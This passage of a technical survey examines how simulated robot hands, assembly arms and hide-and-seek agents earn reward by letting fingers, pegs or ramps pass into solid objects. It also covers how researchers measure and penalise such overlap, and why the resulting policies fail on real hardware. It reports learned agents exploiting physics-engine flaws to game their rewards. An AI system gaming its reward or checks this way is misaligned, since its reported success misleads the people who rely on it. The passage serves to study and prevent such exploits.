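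Erez and colleagues disclose that they developed MuJoCo. They restricted the models to hinge joints, spheres and capsules so that every engine could run them, and left open whether tuning would help the other engines.

The finger controllers may explain much of the gap. Explicit damping, which uses the joint's speed at the start of the time step, becomes unstable when the step is too long for a light part. If the last segment of a finger is 25 mm long and weighs 10 g, the damping in this test (0.005 N·m·s/rad) makes it unstable at steps above roughly 0.8 ms, even when the hand is empty. Implicit damping avoids that limit. The two engines with built-in controllers tolerated the longest steps, so the factor of 500 doesn't measure contact quality alone.

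The test recorded only whether the hand dropped the capsule. The paper gives no overlap depths for the grasp, and a hand whose fingers had sunk deep into the capsule would still have passed. At a 16 ms time step, MuJoCo's current rules require a contact time constant of at least 32 ms. With that time constant, each finger in the earlier squeezing example would sink about 10 mm into the object, so a grasp can hold at a long time step and still be inaccurate.

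Every engine held the capsule when the time step was short enough. At longer steps, according to Erez and colleagues, an engine in effect simulates different physics, in which the hand can't hold it. Time step still matters for training. Abuelsamen reports a physics step of 1/120 s (8.3 ms) for the Shadow Hand in Isaac Gym, four times the longest step at which PhysX could hold the capsule in 2015. PhysX has changed its solver since then, so the old limit may no longer apply.

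### When deeper overlap raises the success rate

In *D-Grasp*, Christen, Kocabas and colleagues (2021) give the clearest description of a simulated hand holding an object by overlapping it. They trained a policy to pick up household objects with a simulated human hand in RaiSim. For each grasp, the policy received a single static hand pose as a reference, taken from motion capture, a grasp generator or a photograph.

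For comparison, they also tested the reference grasps without a policy. They placed the object in the hand in the reference pose and had a controller hold that pose. A grasp succeeded if the object stayed in the hand for five seconds with no table underneath. Of the test grasps from motion capture, 35% succeeded, and on average 4.4 cm³ of the hand was inside the object.

They then tried to correct small gaps and overlaps in the references by moving points on the hand skeleton to the nearest points on the object. The success rate rose to 50%, but the overlap more than doubled, to 9.7 cm³. Many of those points are at the centres of the joints, which is probably why the overlap grew. If the centre of a finger joint is on the surface of a cup, half the thickness of the finger is inside the cup.

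The policy did better on average, at 63% with 1.8 cm³ of overlap, but not for every object:

| Object | Corrected reference: success | Corrected reference: overlap | Policy: success | Policy: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 100% | 13.4 cm³ | 50% | 1.6 cm³ |
| Bleach bottle | 80% | 15.4 cm³ | 60% | 2.1 cm³ |
| Pitcher | 50% | 25.5 cm³ | 50% | 3.1 cm³ |
| Coffee can | 17% | 10.7 cm³ | 83% | 1.7 cm³ |

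Christen and colleagues explain the results for the bowl and the bleach bottle by saying that an object can become "entangled within the hand mesh" and then can't fall. They advise against interpreting the success rate without the other measures.

Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the grasps without the overlap, and they used only about six test grasps per object. The coffee can shows that deep overlap doesn't guarantee a hold. The entangled grasps also came from fixed poses rather than a learned policy. Still, a policy trained to pass the same five-second test would get the same reward for an entangled bowl as for a good grip.

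### Zero overlap and 1.8 cubic centimetres

Christen and colleagues report zero overlap for their policy inside the physics simulation, but 1.8 cm³ in their results tables. Both figures can be correct because they describe different shapes.

To save computation, the simulation used simple shapes for the hand and simplified meshes for the objects, such as a plain cylinder for a soup can. The zero refers to these shapes. For the tables, the researchers took the hand's pose at the end of the grasping phase, put the original detailed hand and object meshes in that pose and measured how much they overlapped, without simulating any physics.

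A finger might have a radius of 8 mm in the detailed mesh but 7 mm in the simulation. When the simulated finger just touches a can, the detailed finger is 1 mm inside it. That 1 mm adds to the overlap volume but does not affect the simulated force on the can. The volume therefore indicates how realistic the pose looks, but it can't show whether the policy gained anything from overlap in the simulation.

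Converting an overlap volume into a depth also requires knowing the overlap's shape. One cubic centimetre could be an overlap 1 mm deep across the palm or 1 cm deep at a single fingertip.

### Reaching through the table

*D-Grasp* contains better evidence of a learned hand policy that benefited from unrealistic contact, but the contact was with the table. Some of the reference grasps came from programs that ignore the table, so the hand might have to approach from below. To make the comparison fair, Christen and colleagues let the hand pass through the table in those experiments.

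Thin objects had been the hardest for the policy to pick up. With motion-capture references and a solid table, it succeeded in 13% of test grasps with scissors and none with a large marker pen. With generated references and a table that the hand could pass through, it succeeded in 60% with the scissors and 50% with the pen. The researchers attribute the improvement partly to the lack of contact between the hand and the table.

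A real hand can't reach through a table to get under a pair of scissors, so doing so in simulation is a contact exploit if the rewards depended on it. However, the references changed at the same time, and the researchers did not rerun the same policy with a solid table.

### Grasp datasets and their depth limits

Many hand policies learn from large sets of computer-generated grasps. A program searches for hand poses that touch an object at suitable points, and a physics simulation then tests whether each pose holds the object.

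Some of those tests would pass an object that is entangled with the hand. *DexGraspNet* (2022) pulls the object in six directions in turn and requires it to still be touching the hand after 100 simulation steps. Fingers sunk into the object easily meet that requirement, so *DexGraspNet* also rejects any grasp in which the hand penetrates the object by more than 1 mm. *DexGraspNet 2.0* (2024) allows 2 mm but makes the object harder to hold by setting the friction coefficient to 0.2. Of 280 million starting poses, 16% led to grasps that passed both tests.

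| Work | Simulator | Test of the hold | Rejects overlap above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DexGraspNet* | Isaac Gym | Gravity from six directions, 100 steps | 1 mm |
| Shao and Xiao | Isaac Gym | Six trials of 2 s at random angles | 1.5 mm in total |
| *DexGraspNet 2.0* | Isaac Gym | Gravity from six directions, 60 steps | 2 mm |
| *Dexonomy* | MuJoCo | Pushes from six directions | 10 mm |

*BODex* (2024) reports the maximum penetration depth in MuJoCo alongside the success rate and cautions that either figure alone may mislead. *SynManDex* (2026) discards grasp keyframes with excessive penetration.

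These limits apply only to poses that a program generated. A policy trained on those poses may still exceed the limits by squeezing harder or placing its fingers differently.

### Two hands

Shao and Xiao generated two-handed grasps of large objects such as pots, buckets and boxes, with two Shadow Hands. Their 1.5 mm limit applies to overlap between the hands and the object, between the two hands, and within each hand. They set the friction coefficient to 3, a very high value. At that value, two hands pressing on opposite sides of a 1 kg pot could hold it up by friction with about 1.6 N each. With the coefficient of 0.2 used in *DexGraspNet 2.0*, each hand would need about 25 N.

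Abuelsamen reports that 54% of these grasps succeeded in Isaac Gym, and that overlap was the main cause of failure. This is presumably the rate for the original search method, because Shao and Xiao give 69.87% for a faster neural network trained on its results. *BiDexGrasp* (2026) later retested the grasps in MuJoCo. According to Abuelsamen, about half as many succeeded, and the overlap was more than a centimetre deep.

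The drop can't be attributed to overlap alone, because the rerun also used a lower friction coefficient, which could have halved the success rate by itself.

The depth is harder to explain, given the 1.5 mm limit. The rerun may have included grasps that the limit would have rejected. Shao and Xiao also measure overlap only at selected points on the hand, so they could miss a deep overlap between those points. If the rerun gave a bucket a convex hull, the bucket's inside would be solid, and fingers hooked over the rim would be centimetres deep in it. Comparing the two engines with the same shapes, friction and grasps would settle the question.

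The closest case to a learned policy getting credit for overlap is a simulated handover experiment by Frau-Alfaro and colleagues that Abuelsamen describes. One robot hand held an object still while a policy controlled the hand that took it. The success rate with a short prism was 94% over 100 episodes. This includes episodes in which the simulator failed to resolve the collisions and the object passed through the first hand's fingers.

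A real hand that keeps its fingers closed doesn't let go so easily, so the 94% overstates how often the handover would work with solid fingers. Abuelsamen doesn't say in how many episodes the object was pulled through the fingers. It is also unclear whether the policy learned to do this or it just happened in some episodes. The paper reports no experiment on a real robot.

### Overlap copied from human hands

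Many policies learn to handle objects by imitating recorded human motion, and in these recordings the hand often already overlaps the object. A person's fingertip flattens against a cup, but the digital hand fitted to the recording may stay round and cut into the cup. Small errors in the measured position of the hand or cup have the same effect.

Some datasets include the overlap in their labels. Abuelsamen explains that ARCTIC, a dataset of two-handed motion, counts hand points that have gone through the object's surface as touching it. TACO, another such dataset, fits the hand using two opposing terms, one that pulls it toward the object and one that penalises overlap.

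The next step, called retargeting, converts the human motion into motion for a robot hand. It can add more overlap, because a common measure of its error sums the differences in joint angles and leaves out the object. Suppose a straight finger has segments of 45, 25 and 25 mm, and each joint is off by 3 degrees in the same direction. These small errors put the fingertip about 9 mm out of place, enough to go through a pen.

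The policy then earns reward for staying close to this converted motion. If the reference has a fingertip sunk 5 mm into a cup, the policy earns the most tracking reward by sinking its own fingertip 5 mm in. With a soft contact of 2,500 N/m, this takes 12.5 N of force. With a hard contact, the finger stops at the surface, and the policy loses a little reward however hard it presses. Policies trained on the same reference can therefore learn different grips in different simulators.

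DexTrack trains a simulated hand to follow reference motions retargeted from human motion, starting with easier versions of difficult ones. Abuelsamen reports that DexTrack's researchers have a formula for penetration depth but apply it only to the reference motions, not to the trained policy's motions. They present the policy's ability to cope with "severe hand-object penetrations" in the references as a sign of robustness.

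A simulator that pushes the fingers back to the surface can turn a bad reference into a workable grip, as the *D-Grasp* policy's lower average overlap suggests. But the policy could also have kept some of the overlap and used it to hold the object. The success rate would be the same in both cases, and only a measurement during the rollouts could distinguish them.

TopoRetarget, a retargeting method, limits overlap while it converts the motion but doesn't measure it again after a policy has trained on the converted motion. DexMachina replays its references against a fixed object to remove the overlap, but it doesn't measure overlap during rollouts either.

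An imitation reward can also teach a policy to avoid the object. According to Abuelsamen, a simulated body in PhysHOI could score best on imitation by never touching the object, because contact would knock the body off the reference motion. PhysHOI's designers added a reward for making the right contacts. Such a reward solves the avoidance problem, but unless it also depends on penetration depth, a finger inside the object earns it too.

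### How often researchers measure the overlap

Abuelsamen searched 113 papers on learned robot hands for measurements of penetration depth. None reported how far the hand sank into the object in the simulation its policy ran in. *D-Grasp* came closest by reporting the volume of overlap between hand and object, but it calculated that volume with different shapes from those in the simulation.

This is one person's unreviewed count, made with help from a language model. To check it, he reread a random 25 of the 85 papers that his notes marked as not addressing penetration, along with any released code. He found no missed measurements, though statistically up to 8 of the 85 could still contain one. His collection may also have gaps, since his original search missed *D-Grasp* itself.

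It is unclear how common these grasps are, because measurements of penetration depth are lacking. Some researchers leave depth out because they assume it is zero. ArtiGrasp, which presents a two-handed system, omits the measure because the simulations in its comparison showed "no interpenetration", as quoted by Abuelsamen. With soft contacts, such as MuJoCo's, that assumption would be wrong for any finger pressing on an object.

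Even a measured depth would not prove an exploit. Abuelsamen points out that in the GRAB dataset, which recorded people holding real objects, hands and objects overlap by 3.25 mm on average, although GRAB doesn't specify whether it averaged the deepest points or something else. *DexGraspNet*'s 1 mm limit could reject many of these grasps, so a limit strict enough to exclude cages may also exclude good human grips.

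When a simulated hand pinches an object by flat, vertical sides, one way to test whether friction or the sunken fingers are holding it up is to set friction to zero. The object falls if friction was holding it and stays up if the sunken fingers are caging it. The test doesn't work for a hand wrapped around a ball, because real fingers underneath the ball would also hold it up without friction.

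## How do policies push parts and objects through solid walls?

In assembly tasks, the overlap that matters is between the part the robot holds and the part that receives it. If a simulated peg can sink into the rim of a hole, a policy can finish the insertion without lining the peg up.

### Pressing harder than the wall pushes back

Like the simulated fingers described earlier, many robot arms act as a spring that pulls toward a target, and the target can lie inside a wall. Let $K$ be the stiffness of the arm, $k$ the stiffness of the contact and $D$ the distance from the wall's surface to the target inside it. The held part stops where the two forces balance, at a depth of

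$$\delta = \frac{K}{K+k}\,D$$

*IndustReal* set its real robot arm's sideways stiffness to 1,000, presumably in newtons per metre. With a contact stiffness of 50,000 N/m, an arm that soft would push a part 1 mm into a wall, with a force of 50 N, if its target were 51 mm inside the wall. MuJoCo's default contact is much softer for a light part, so 2.5 N would push a 50 g peg just as deep.

How deep the target can go depends on how the controller interprets the policy's actions. If it measures each new target from the hand's current position, the target is never more than one action ahead, which caps the force. On the real robot, *IndustReal* instead added each action to the previous target, because this helps the arm overcome friction in its joints. But when something blocks the part, the target keeps moving and the force keeps growing, so *IndustReal* limited how far the target could get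 ahead of the hand.

Some industrial arms hardly yield to contact. Vuong and Pham model such an arm with a controller that cancels the contact force, so the arm keeps following its commanded path. In effect, $K$ is infinite, and the part sinks in by the whole distance $D$. A real arm would stop, or something would bend. Their policy therefore commands a force as well as a velocity, and it loses 2 points of reward at any step where the measured force exceeds a limit.

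A policy only has to push a thin part past the middle of the wall. The correction then pushes it out on the far side, as with the wire and the metal sheet earlier.

### A misaligned peg in a tight hole

The pegs in *IndustReal* had clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. If clearance means the difference in diameter, a round peg with 0.5 mm of clearance fits only when its centre is within 0.25 mm of the hole's centre.

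Suppose such a peg comes down 1.25 mm off centre, so that 1 mm of its edge lands on the solid rim. At first the shortest way out of the overlap is up, and the rim supports the peg as it should. But if the arm presses the peg more than 1 mm into the rim, the shortest way out becomes sideways. The contact force then pushes the peg toward the centre of the hole, which helps it go in.

Tolerating overlap between the peg and the rim of the hole would make the task far easier. During training, *IndustReal* added a random error of up to 1 mm along each axis to the target position that the policy observed. Suppose a policy simply lowers the peg at the observed position, and the error stays fixed for the whole episode. About 5% of round pegs would go in if the rim were solid, compared with about 97% if 1 mm of overlap were tolerated. A policy that doesn't push the peg through the rim has to slide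 it across the surface until it drops into the hole, as the real robot did.

Penetration also lets the peg tilt further. At a depth of 20 mm, a peg with 0.5 mm of clearance can tilt about 1.4 degrees. If it can also penetrate the wall by 1 mm on each side, it can tilt about 7 degrees.

Many real parts fit together more tightly than the parts in earlier simulated assembly work. *Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022), which describes the simulation framework that *IndustReal* builds on, gives a standard clearance of about 0.1 mm for a 4 mm peg. It reports that earlier work in MuJoCo typically used 0.5 to 10 mm. With a 0.1 mm clearance, an overlap of 0.1 mm on each side triples the room the peg has to move.

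Some simulated parts are shaped so that they can't fit together. Narang and colleagues found, in the public computer models for a standard assembly benchmark, a network plug and socket whose shapes intersect. A policy could insert the plug only by making it overlap the socket, however good the contact solver was. The researchers supplied corrected models for the benchmark's parts.

### Measuring the overlap in IndustReal

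*IndustReal* trained its policies in Isaac Gym with a simulated Franka arm and 120 physics steps per second. To deal with the overlap that a real-time solver leaves, it proposed the simulation-aware policy update, which measures the overlap and adjusts how much the policy learns from each episode.

To measure penetration, the program takes 1,000 points sampled on or inside the peg, moves them to the peg's current pose, and finds the closest point on the socket's surface to each one. If a point is inside the solid part of the socket, its depth is its distance to that surface. The program returns the largest depth.

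This check takes little compute on a GPU, but it can miss some overlap. If a round peg is 16 mm across and 50 mm long, 1,000 points spread over its surface are about 1.7 mm apart, so a small corner of the peg could cut into the rim between them. Thin walls are a bigger problem because no point inside a 1.5 mm wall can be more than 0.75 mm from its surface, so a peg could pass straight through without exceeding a 1 mm limit. The program also compares only the peg and the socket, so it doesn't detect fingers that have sunk into the peg.

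The timing of the measurement is also unclear. The researchers say they take it each episode, whereas they compute their alignment reward at each time step. If they measure only one pose per episode, a peg could cut through the rim and be clear of it again before they check.

### Four ways to train

The researchers compared four training variants on the peg insertion task. Two of them multiply the episode's return by a weight that falls as the maximum depth $d_{\max}$ grows:

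$$w = 1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{d_{\max}}{\epsilon_d}\right)$$

If $\epsilon_d$ is 1 mm, an episode with 0.2 mm of overlap keeps 80% of its return, one with 0.5 mm keeps 54%, and one with 1 mm keeps 24%. This discourages overlap only if the return is positive, because shrinking a negative return raises it. The alignment reward in *IndustReal* is minus the logarithm of an average distance, so it is positive when that distance is below one unit. If the unit is the metre, a peg near its hole always earns a positive reward.

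The filter discards any episode with more than 1 mm of overlap, so the policy learns nothing from that episode.

| Variant | Overlap below 1 mm | Overlap above 1 mm | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Full return | Full return | At most 40% |
| Filter only | Full return | Discarded | At most 40% |
| Weight only | Weighted return | Weighted return | At most 40% |
| Filter and weight | Weighted return | Discarded | 84.9–87.6% |

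The researchers tested each variant with 5 random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They calculated the success rate under several limits on overlap, from 0.5 mm to no limit. The combined variant's success rate stayed between 84.9% and 87.6% at every limit.

They don't explain why the filter and the weight each fail alone. The filter alone gives the policy no reason to prefer 0.1 mm of overlap to 0.9 mm, and the weight alone still lets the policy learn from badly corrupted episodes. Luck may also have played a part, because two training runs of the same method can produce quite different policies, and the five seeds appear to vary the tests rather than the training.

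### Was the baseline cheating?

The baseline's success rate was low whether every success counted or only clean ones did. Even with no limit on overlap, it failed in at least 60% of trials. If it had learned to force pegs through the rim, its success rate should have been high when every success counted.

To count as inserted, a peg had to be within 3 mm of full depth, but the stated threshold for its distance from the goal was 10 cm. Unless that is a misprint, a peg driven into the solid block next to the hole would also have counted. Even with this loose criterion, the baseline apparently did not succeed very often.

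The experiment is therefore better evidence that avoiding overlap helps a policy learn than that overlap produces a high-scoring exploit. Avoiding overlap may help because overlap makes the returns noisy. If the simulator sometimes throws a peg out of the rim and sometimes lets it through, the same action can lead to very different returns, so training can't reliably identify which actions were good.

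A policy could still exploit penetration in a smaller way, by pressing the peg into the rim to increase its return without ever inserting it. The alignment reward has a scale of 10 and is added at every time step, while the bonus for completing the task is also 10. Suppose pressing on the rim reduces the average distance from 10 mm to 9 mm. This would raise the reward by about 1 per step, adding as much as the bonus after ten steps. The comparison covers success rates but not returns, so it can't rule this out. Retraining the baseline in a simulator that forbids overlap, as Midas does, would help show whether the policy uses this exploit.

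*IndustReal* motivates its method by claiming that a policy can exploit inaccurate collisions, and cites Muratore and colleagues, whose proof isn't specifically about contact. Narang and colleagues call such exploits a common experience among simulation developers. They therefore take their success in training policies to tighten nuts onto bolts as evidence that their simulator is robust, but a policy that exploited a flaw would also train successfully. Their comparison of simulated contact forces with published measurements from real assembly is better evidence, because a nut sliding through the bolt's threads would probably produce unrealistic forces.

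### The method was never isolated on hardware

The complete *IndustReal* system had success rates of 83% to 99% over 600 trials on a real robot. The highest figure is for picking up pegs, which involves no tight fit. The robot completed 100 of 120 insertions when it started with the part in its gripper, and 107 of 120 when it also had to pick up and transport the part. Most of the incomplete insertions happened because a part wedged in its socket.

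None of these trials isolates the effect of the simulation-aware policy update. The researchers compared the robot with and without the scheme that adds each action to the previous target, but in a task where the hand only had to reach a position. They did not run an insertion policy trained without the overlap check, so the hardware results show that the whole system transfers but not how much the overlap check contributed.

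### A wall made of springs

With soft contact, each contact point adds another spring to the wall, and Vuong and Pham work out the total. If $N$ contacts have the same stiffness $K_c$ and unit normals $\mathbf{n}_i$, their combined stiffness is

$$\mathbf{K}_e = K_c \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{n}_i \mathbf{n}_i^\top$$

Along any one direction, this can range from zero, if every normal is perpendicular to that direction, to $N K_c$, if every normal points along it.

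Suppose an arm presses a peg against a wall with 20 N, and each contact has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. The peg sinks in 2 mm with one contact, 0.5 mm with four and 0.2 mm with ten. The number of contacts can depend on exactly where the peg touches the wall, so a policy could in principle learn to press where the fewest contacts form, although Vuong and Pham did not test for this.

They were more concerned with walls that are too stiff. In one test, they pressed a slightly tilted peg against the surface around a hole, and the simulated force controller became unstable once there were six contacts. To fix this, they grouped similar contacts into a fixed number of clusters, then applied the stiffness scaling that let the simulated box slide down its slope. For training, they limited the total stiffness along each axis to twice that of one contact, so ten contacts facing the same way would each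 keep a fifth of their stiffness.

They then took three policies that had reached 100% success in simulation and ran each 20 times on a real robot. The task was to insert two pins at once, with 0.2 mm of clearance.

| Contact model in training | Real success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clusters, no scaling | 0% | – |
| 4 clusters, no scaling | 100% | 3.63 s |
| 10 clusters, with scaling | 95% | 2.87 s |

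The policy trained with two clusters could push the pins only part of the way in. Vuong and Pham suggest that two clusters gave the policy misleading force readings, because real insertion mostly involves four points of contact. The policy may also have exploited the solver. If the solver acts on only two points, the rest of the pin can sink into the hole's wall with no contact force acting there. Vuong and Pham report no overlap depths, so the failure could be either an exploit or a modelling error.

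The scaling made no clear difference to real-world success, since the unscaled policy with four clusters succeeded every time. The policy with ten clusters was faster because it had learned to tilt the pins to find the holes, while the policy with four mostly slid them around.

### Contacts copied from a real demonstration

*ConCent* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) restricts a policy to contacts that occurred in one real demonstration. A depth camera records a robot picking up a block and inserting it into a box. The program represents each object as a group of small spheres and replays the recorded robot actions in MuJoCo. It repositions the spheres that are near the contacts until the simulated block follows the real one more closely. The replay then shows which spheres should touch at each stage of the task.

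These contacts provide the main reward. If $d_i$ is the distance between the $i$-th pair of spheres that should be touching, the policy earns

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max_i d_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Because the formula uses the pair that is furthest apart, the policy can't earn full reward by making only the easy contacts.

The robot had to fit a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole. (Kim and colleagues describe the clearance as about 2 mm per side, but these dimensions leave 1 mm.) They ran four versions on the real robot from the same 20 starting positions. All four used the same policy to pick up and align the block, so only the insertion differed.

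| Version | Real insertions |
|---|---|
| Full method | 16 of 20 |
| Without adjusting the spheres | 4 of 20 |
| With a hand-designed reward | 10 of 20 |
| Without either (unconstrained training) | 6 of 20 |

With 20 trials each, a difference of 16 successes against 6 would arise by chance only about 1 time in 300. The difference between 16 and 10 is much less certain.

Kim and colleagues argue that unconstrained training exploits unrealistic contacts, and their results are consistent with this. But the table only records what happened on the real robot, so it doesn't show how the unconstrained policy earned its reward in simulation. That policy also trained with the original spheres, which fitted the real contacts poorly, so it may have failed because it learned to insert a block of the wrong shape. Keeping the adjusted spheres and changing only the reward is a fairer test of the reward,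 but the result of that comparison is uncertain. The simulation was also still inaccurate after the adjustment. In a task with 1 mm of clearance, the replayed block was on average 9.1 mm from its real position during the insertion, down from 13.1 mm.

To save computation, the method lets only 78 of the 512 spheres produce contact forces, so a policy can push the others through solid surfaces. Training discourages this by subtracting reward and ending the episode when the penetration is severe.

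The GPU simulator reserves a fixed amount of memory for contacts. When all 512 spheres had contact forces and 512 or more copies of the scene ran in parallel, the contacts no longer fit in that memory. The simulator dropped some of them, and training broke down in all three runs. A dropped contact exerts no force, so a part could go through a wall at that point however stiff the contact settings are.

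### Ramps in a game of hide-and-seek

The best-known agents to exploit contact with walls were simulated spheres rather than robots. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of these spheres to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The spheres moved by applying forces to themselves and could grab boxes and ramps or lock them in place. After a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 point at each time step when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward.

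The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Both teams also found flaws in the physics. According to a list of surprising behaviors relayed by Packt Hub, hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch them upward.

Both tricks would have earned reward, because a seeker can't use a missing ramp to climb into a shelter, and a seeker in the air may be able to see over a wall. It is unclear from the list whether the ramps went through a wall or left some other way. Grabbing may have helped, since a grabbed ramp is tied to the player, who can keep pushing as the ramp sinks into an obstacle.

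The launches are harder to judge because a real ball that rolls up a ramp also leaves it moving upward. A launch is suspicious only if the player rises higher than its speed and pushing could explain. Baker and colleagues confirm that players exploited inaccuracies in the physics simulation, but give no launch heights or penetration depths. OpenAI, where they did the work, says in a post that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit a physics engine.

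The players found such tricks partly because they made so many attempts. With the default settings, hiders took 132 million episodes, or about 32 billion frames, to learn to lock the ramps away from the seekers.

The most famous trick, box surfing, came later. A seeker climbed onto a box, grabbed it and rode it to the hiders' shelter. The rules of the game let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a more accurate contact solver would not have stopped this.

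## Why do these gaits and grasps fail on rigid hardware?

Real surfaces stop a foot or finger sooner than simulated ones and push back harder. Any force or energy that came from the simulator's errors is gone. A policy that relied on overlap can fail in several ways, most of which look just like failures with other causes.

### Missing energy

Suppose a 10 kg robot hops 5 cm high on a simulated floor that returns 80% of the landing energy. Each hop takes 4.9 joules, of which the floor supplies 3.9 and the motors about 1. Concrete returns almost nothing, so the same motor work lifts the robot only 1 cm. The policy still swings the feet forward as if they were 5 cm up, so the robot trips.

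To recover, the policy would have to respond to the shorter hop by pushing harder. The robot's motors may not be strong enough to supply nearly five times the energy, and training only on the springy floor did not require the policy to learn this response. This may be why the trampoline policies described earlier fell within a few time steps on a hard floor.

Grasps can lose a supporting force in the same way. If entanglement with the fingers held the object up in simulation, the real hand must hold it with its ordinary grip alone, which may be too weak.

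### Positions that real parts can't reach

Suppose a simulated hand presses down on a box until its palm is 4 mm inside the lid. This brings the fingertips low enough to hook under the lid's rim. On the real box, the palm stops at the surface and the fingertips end up 4 mm higher, against the side of the rim. When the arm lifts, the fingers slide off.

A gait in which the legs pass through each other fails more violently. The policy sends a joint target beyond the point where the real legs collide, and the controller keeps driving the joint toward it. If the joint's stiffness is 40 N·m/rad and the other leg blocks it 0.3 radians short of the target, the motor applies 12 N·m. At a point 30 cm down the leg, this pushes against the leg the robot is standing on with a force of 40 N.

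### Earlier support and harder landings

A soft simulated floor supports the robot's full weight only after the foot has sunk in. If the foot sinks 5 mm, a rigid floor supports the robot 5 mm higher, and a foot descending at 0.25 m/s gets full support 20 ms earlier than in training. A policy that updates its commands 50 times a second is then one update behind.

The force also rises faster. Suppose the moving part of a leg acts like a 1 kg mass and lands at 1 m/s. We ignore gravity and any push from the rest of the robot, and assume that the floor stops the foot with a constant force. The work done by the force must equal the foot's kinetic energy, so for a stopping distance $s$,

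$$F = \frac{mv^2}{2s}$$

Stopping the foot over 5 mm takes an average force of 100 N for 10 ms. Stopping it over 0.5 mm takes 1,000 N for 1 ms, because the foot must lose the same momentum in a tenth of the time.

The longer distance is realistic for a simulation, since a body landing at this speed sinks about 7 mm with MuJoCo's default contact settings. The shorter distance is an assumption about a hard foot on concrete. A real robot's leg also bends a little, which lowers the force.

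A penalty for hard landings may not prevent this problem. If the reward penalises contact forces above 500 N, the simulated landing stays below that threshold and incurs no penalty, so training does not favour a gentler landing.

Some of the impact load passes through the gear teeth, because the landing has to stop the motor as well as the leg. A geared motor spins much faster than the joint it drives, and its inertia felt at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a ratio of 50 multiplies it by 2,500. If the spinning part has an inertia of 0.00002 kg·m² and the foot is 20 cm from the joint, stopping the motor is like stopping another 1.25 kg at the foot.

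A policy can also damage a robot without any error in the contact forces. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) trained a four-fingered Allegro Hand in simulation to turn a cube to a series of target orientations. On the real hand, aggressive movements or heavy use could burn the ribbon cables in the fingers, once with visible smoke. They smoothed the policy's commands partly to protect the hardware.

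### Parts that stick

A soft simulated wall can also produce too little friction. Suppose an arm lowers a peg into a hole but aims 1 mm too far to one side, so the peg presses on the wall. The arm's sideways stiffness is 20,000 N/m and the simulated wall's is 5,000 N/m. Together they act like a single spring of 4,000 N/m, so the sideways force is 4 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, friction can resist the insertion with up to 2 N, and a downward push of 8 N overcomes it.

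A rigid wall doesn't yield, so the arm presses against it with 20 N. Friction can then resist with up to 10 N, so the same 8 N push leaves the peg stuck.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly*, Vuong and Pham (2023) trained several policies in MuJoCo to insert pegs, some with clearances below 0.1 mm. One policy, which moved the hand in small steps 40 times a second, took only 1.23 seconds on average in simulation. On the real robot, it failed every time because the contact force grew too large. That fits a simulated wall that was too soft, but they did not measure the overlap between peg and wall, and sideways forces had also blocked the peg during training in simulation.

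A part can also stick for reasons unrelated to overlap. Handa and colleagues had put tape on their robot's palm for another task, and the tape stopped the cube from sliding. When the cube stuck, the fingers pushed at it aggressively. Removing the tape let the cube slide again.

### Judging contact from position

A policy can also fail because it learned to detect contact from position. Suppose a simulated peg sinks 0.3 mm into a wall whenever the arm presses it there. The policy can learn to treat a peg position beyond the wall's surface as a sign of contact and a cue to start the next step of the task. A real peg stops at the surface, so the policy treats it as not yet touching and keeps commanding the arm to move toward the wall. The peg doesn't move, so the policy receives the same position again and tends to repeat the command.

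Vuong and Pham saw something similar with their main method, in which the policy chose from 13 ready-made movements, such as moving sideways until the force sensor registered the next contact. Two failures were common on the real robot. Either the policy kept choosing a "move until contact" action after the peg had already made contact, which locked the robot in place, or the peg did not line up with the hole.

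The robot had a force sensor, but the policy used its reading only to select between two sets of movements, one for free space and one for contact. Within each set, it chose a movement based on the peg's position and angle relative to the hole. Vuong and Pham suspect that this made the policy vulnerable to overlap in the simulated contacts and to differences in the size of the parts. They suggest giving the policy the contact force as an input, but they had not tested the explanation or the remedy.

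Overlap may not have been the main cause. Training included shifts of up to 1 mm along each axis in the estimated position of the hole. If the arm and peg act like a 3 kg mass at the contact, MuJoCo's default settings give less than 0.2 mm of overlap at 12 N, the highest force threshold for ending a "move until contact" action. A policy that copes with errors of up to 1 mm should cope with that much overlap. Softer contact settings would make overlap a more plausible main cause.

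### Simulated tosses of a real cube

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared simulators with recordings of 550 real tosses of an acrylic cube, 10 cm wide and weighing 0.37 kg, onto a wooden table. They started each simulated toss from the recorded position and velocity, then searched for the stiffness, damping and friction that brought each simulator closest to the recordings. They used the same tosses to fit these settings and to measure the errors.

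| Engine | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 mm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 mm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 mm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The friction coefficient measured by tilting the table was 0.18, so the best-fitting value partly compensated for other errors in each engine. The rotation errors varied widely from toss to toss. In Drake and Bullet, the simulated cube bounced too little. Occasionally it slid where the real cube had bounced, and the two settled on different faces.

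Stiffness made little difference above a threshold, although MuJoCo and Bullet also needed enough damping. Shortening the time step below 1/1480 s did not improve any engine's predictions.

MuJoCo's contacts lasted longer, with lower peak forces and deeper penetration. By MuJoCo's contact formulas, a body that lands at 1 m/s with the best-fitting settings sinks about 1 cm and rebounds at roughly 37% of its arrival speed. Acosta and colleagues estimate that the real cube kept 12.5% of its speed.

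Acosta and colleagues also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They applied the motor torques measured on the real robot in both simulators and looked at the 50 ms around each landing. Both simulators reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis well, and a wide range of contact settings gave about equally good results. They conclude that simulators reproduce the overall motion of an impact and that users don't need to identify the contact settings extensively.

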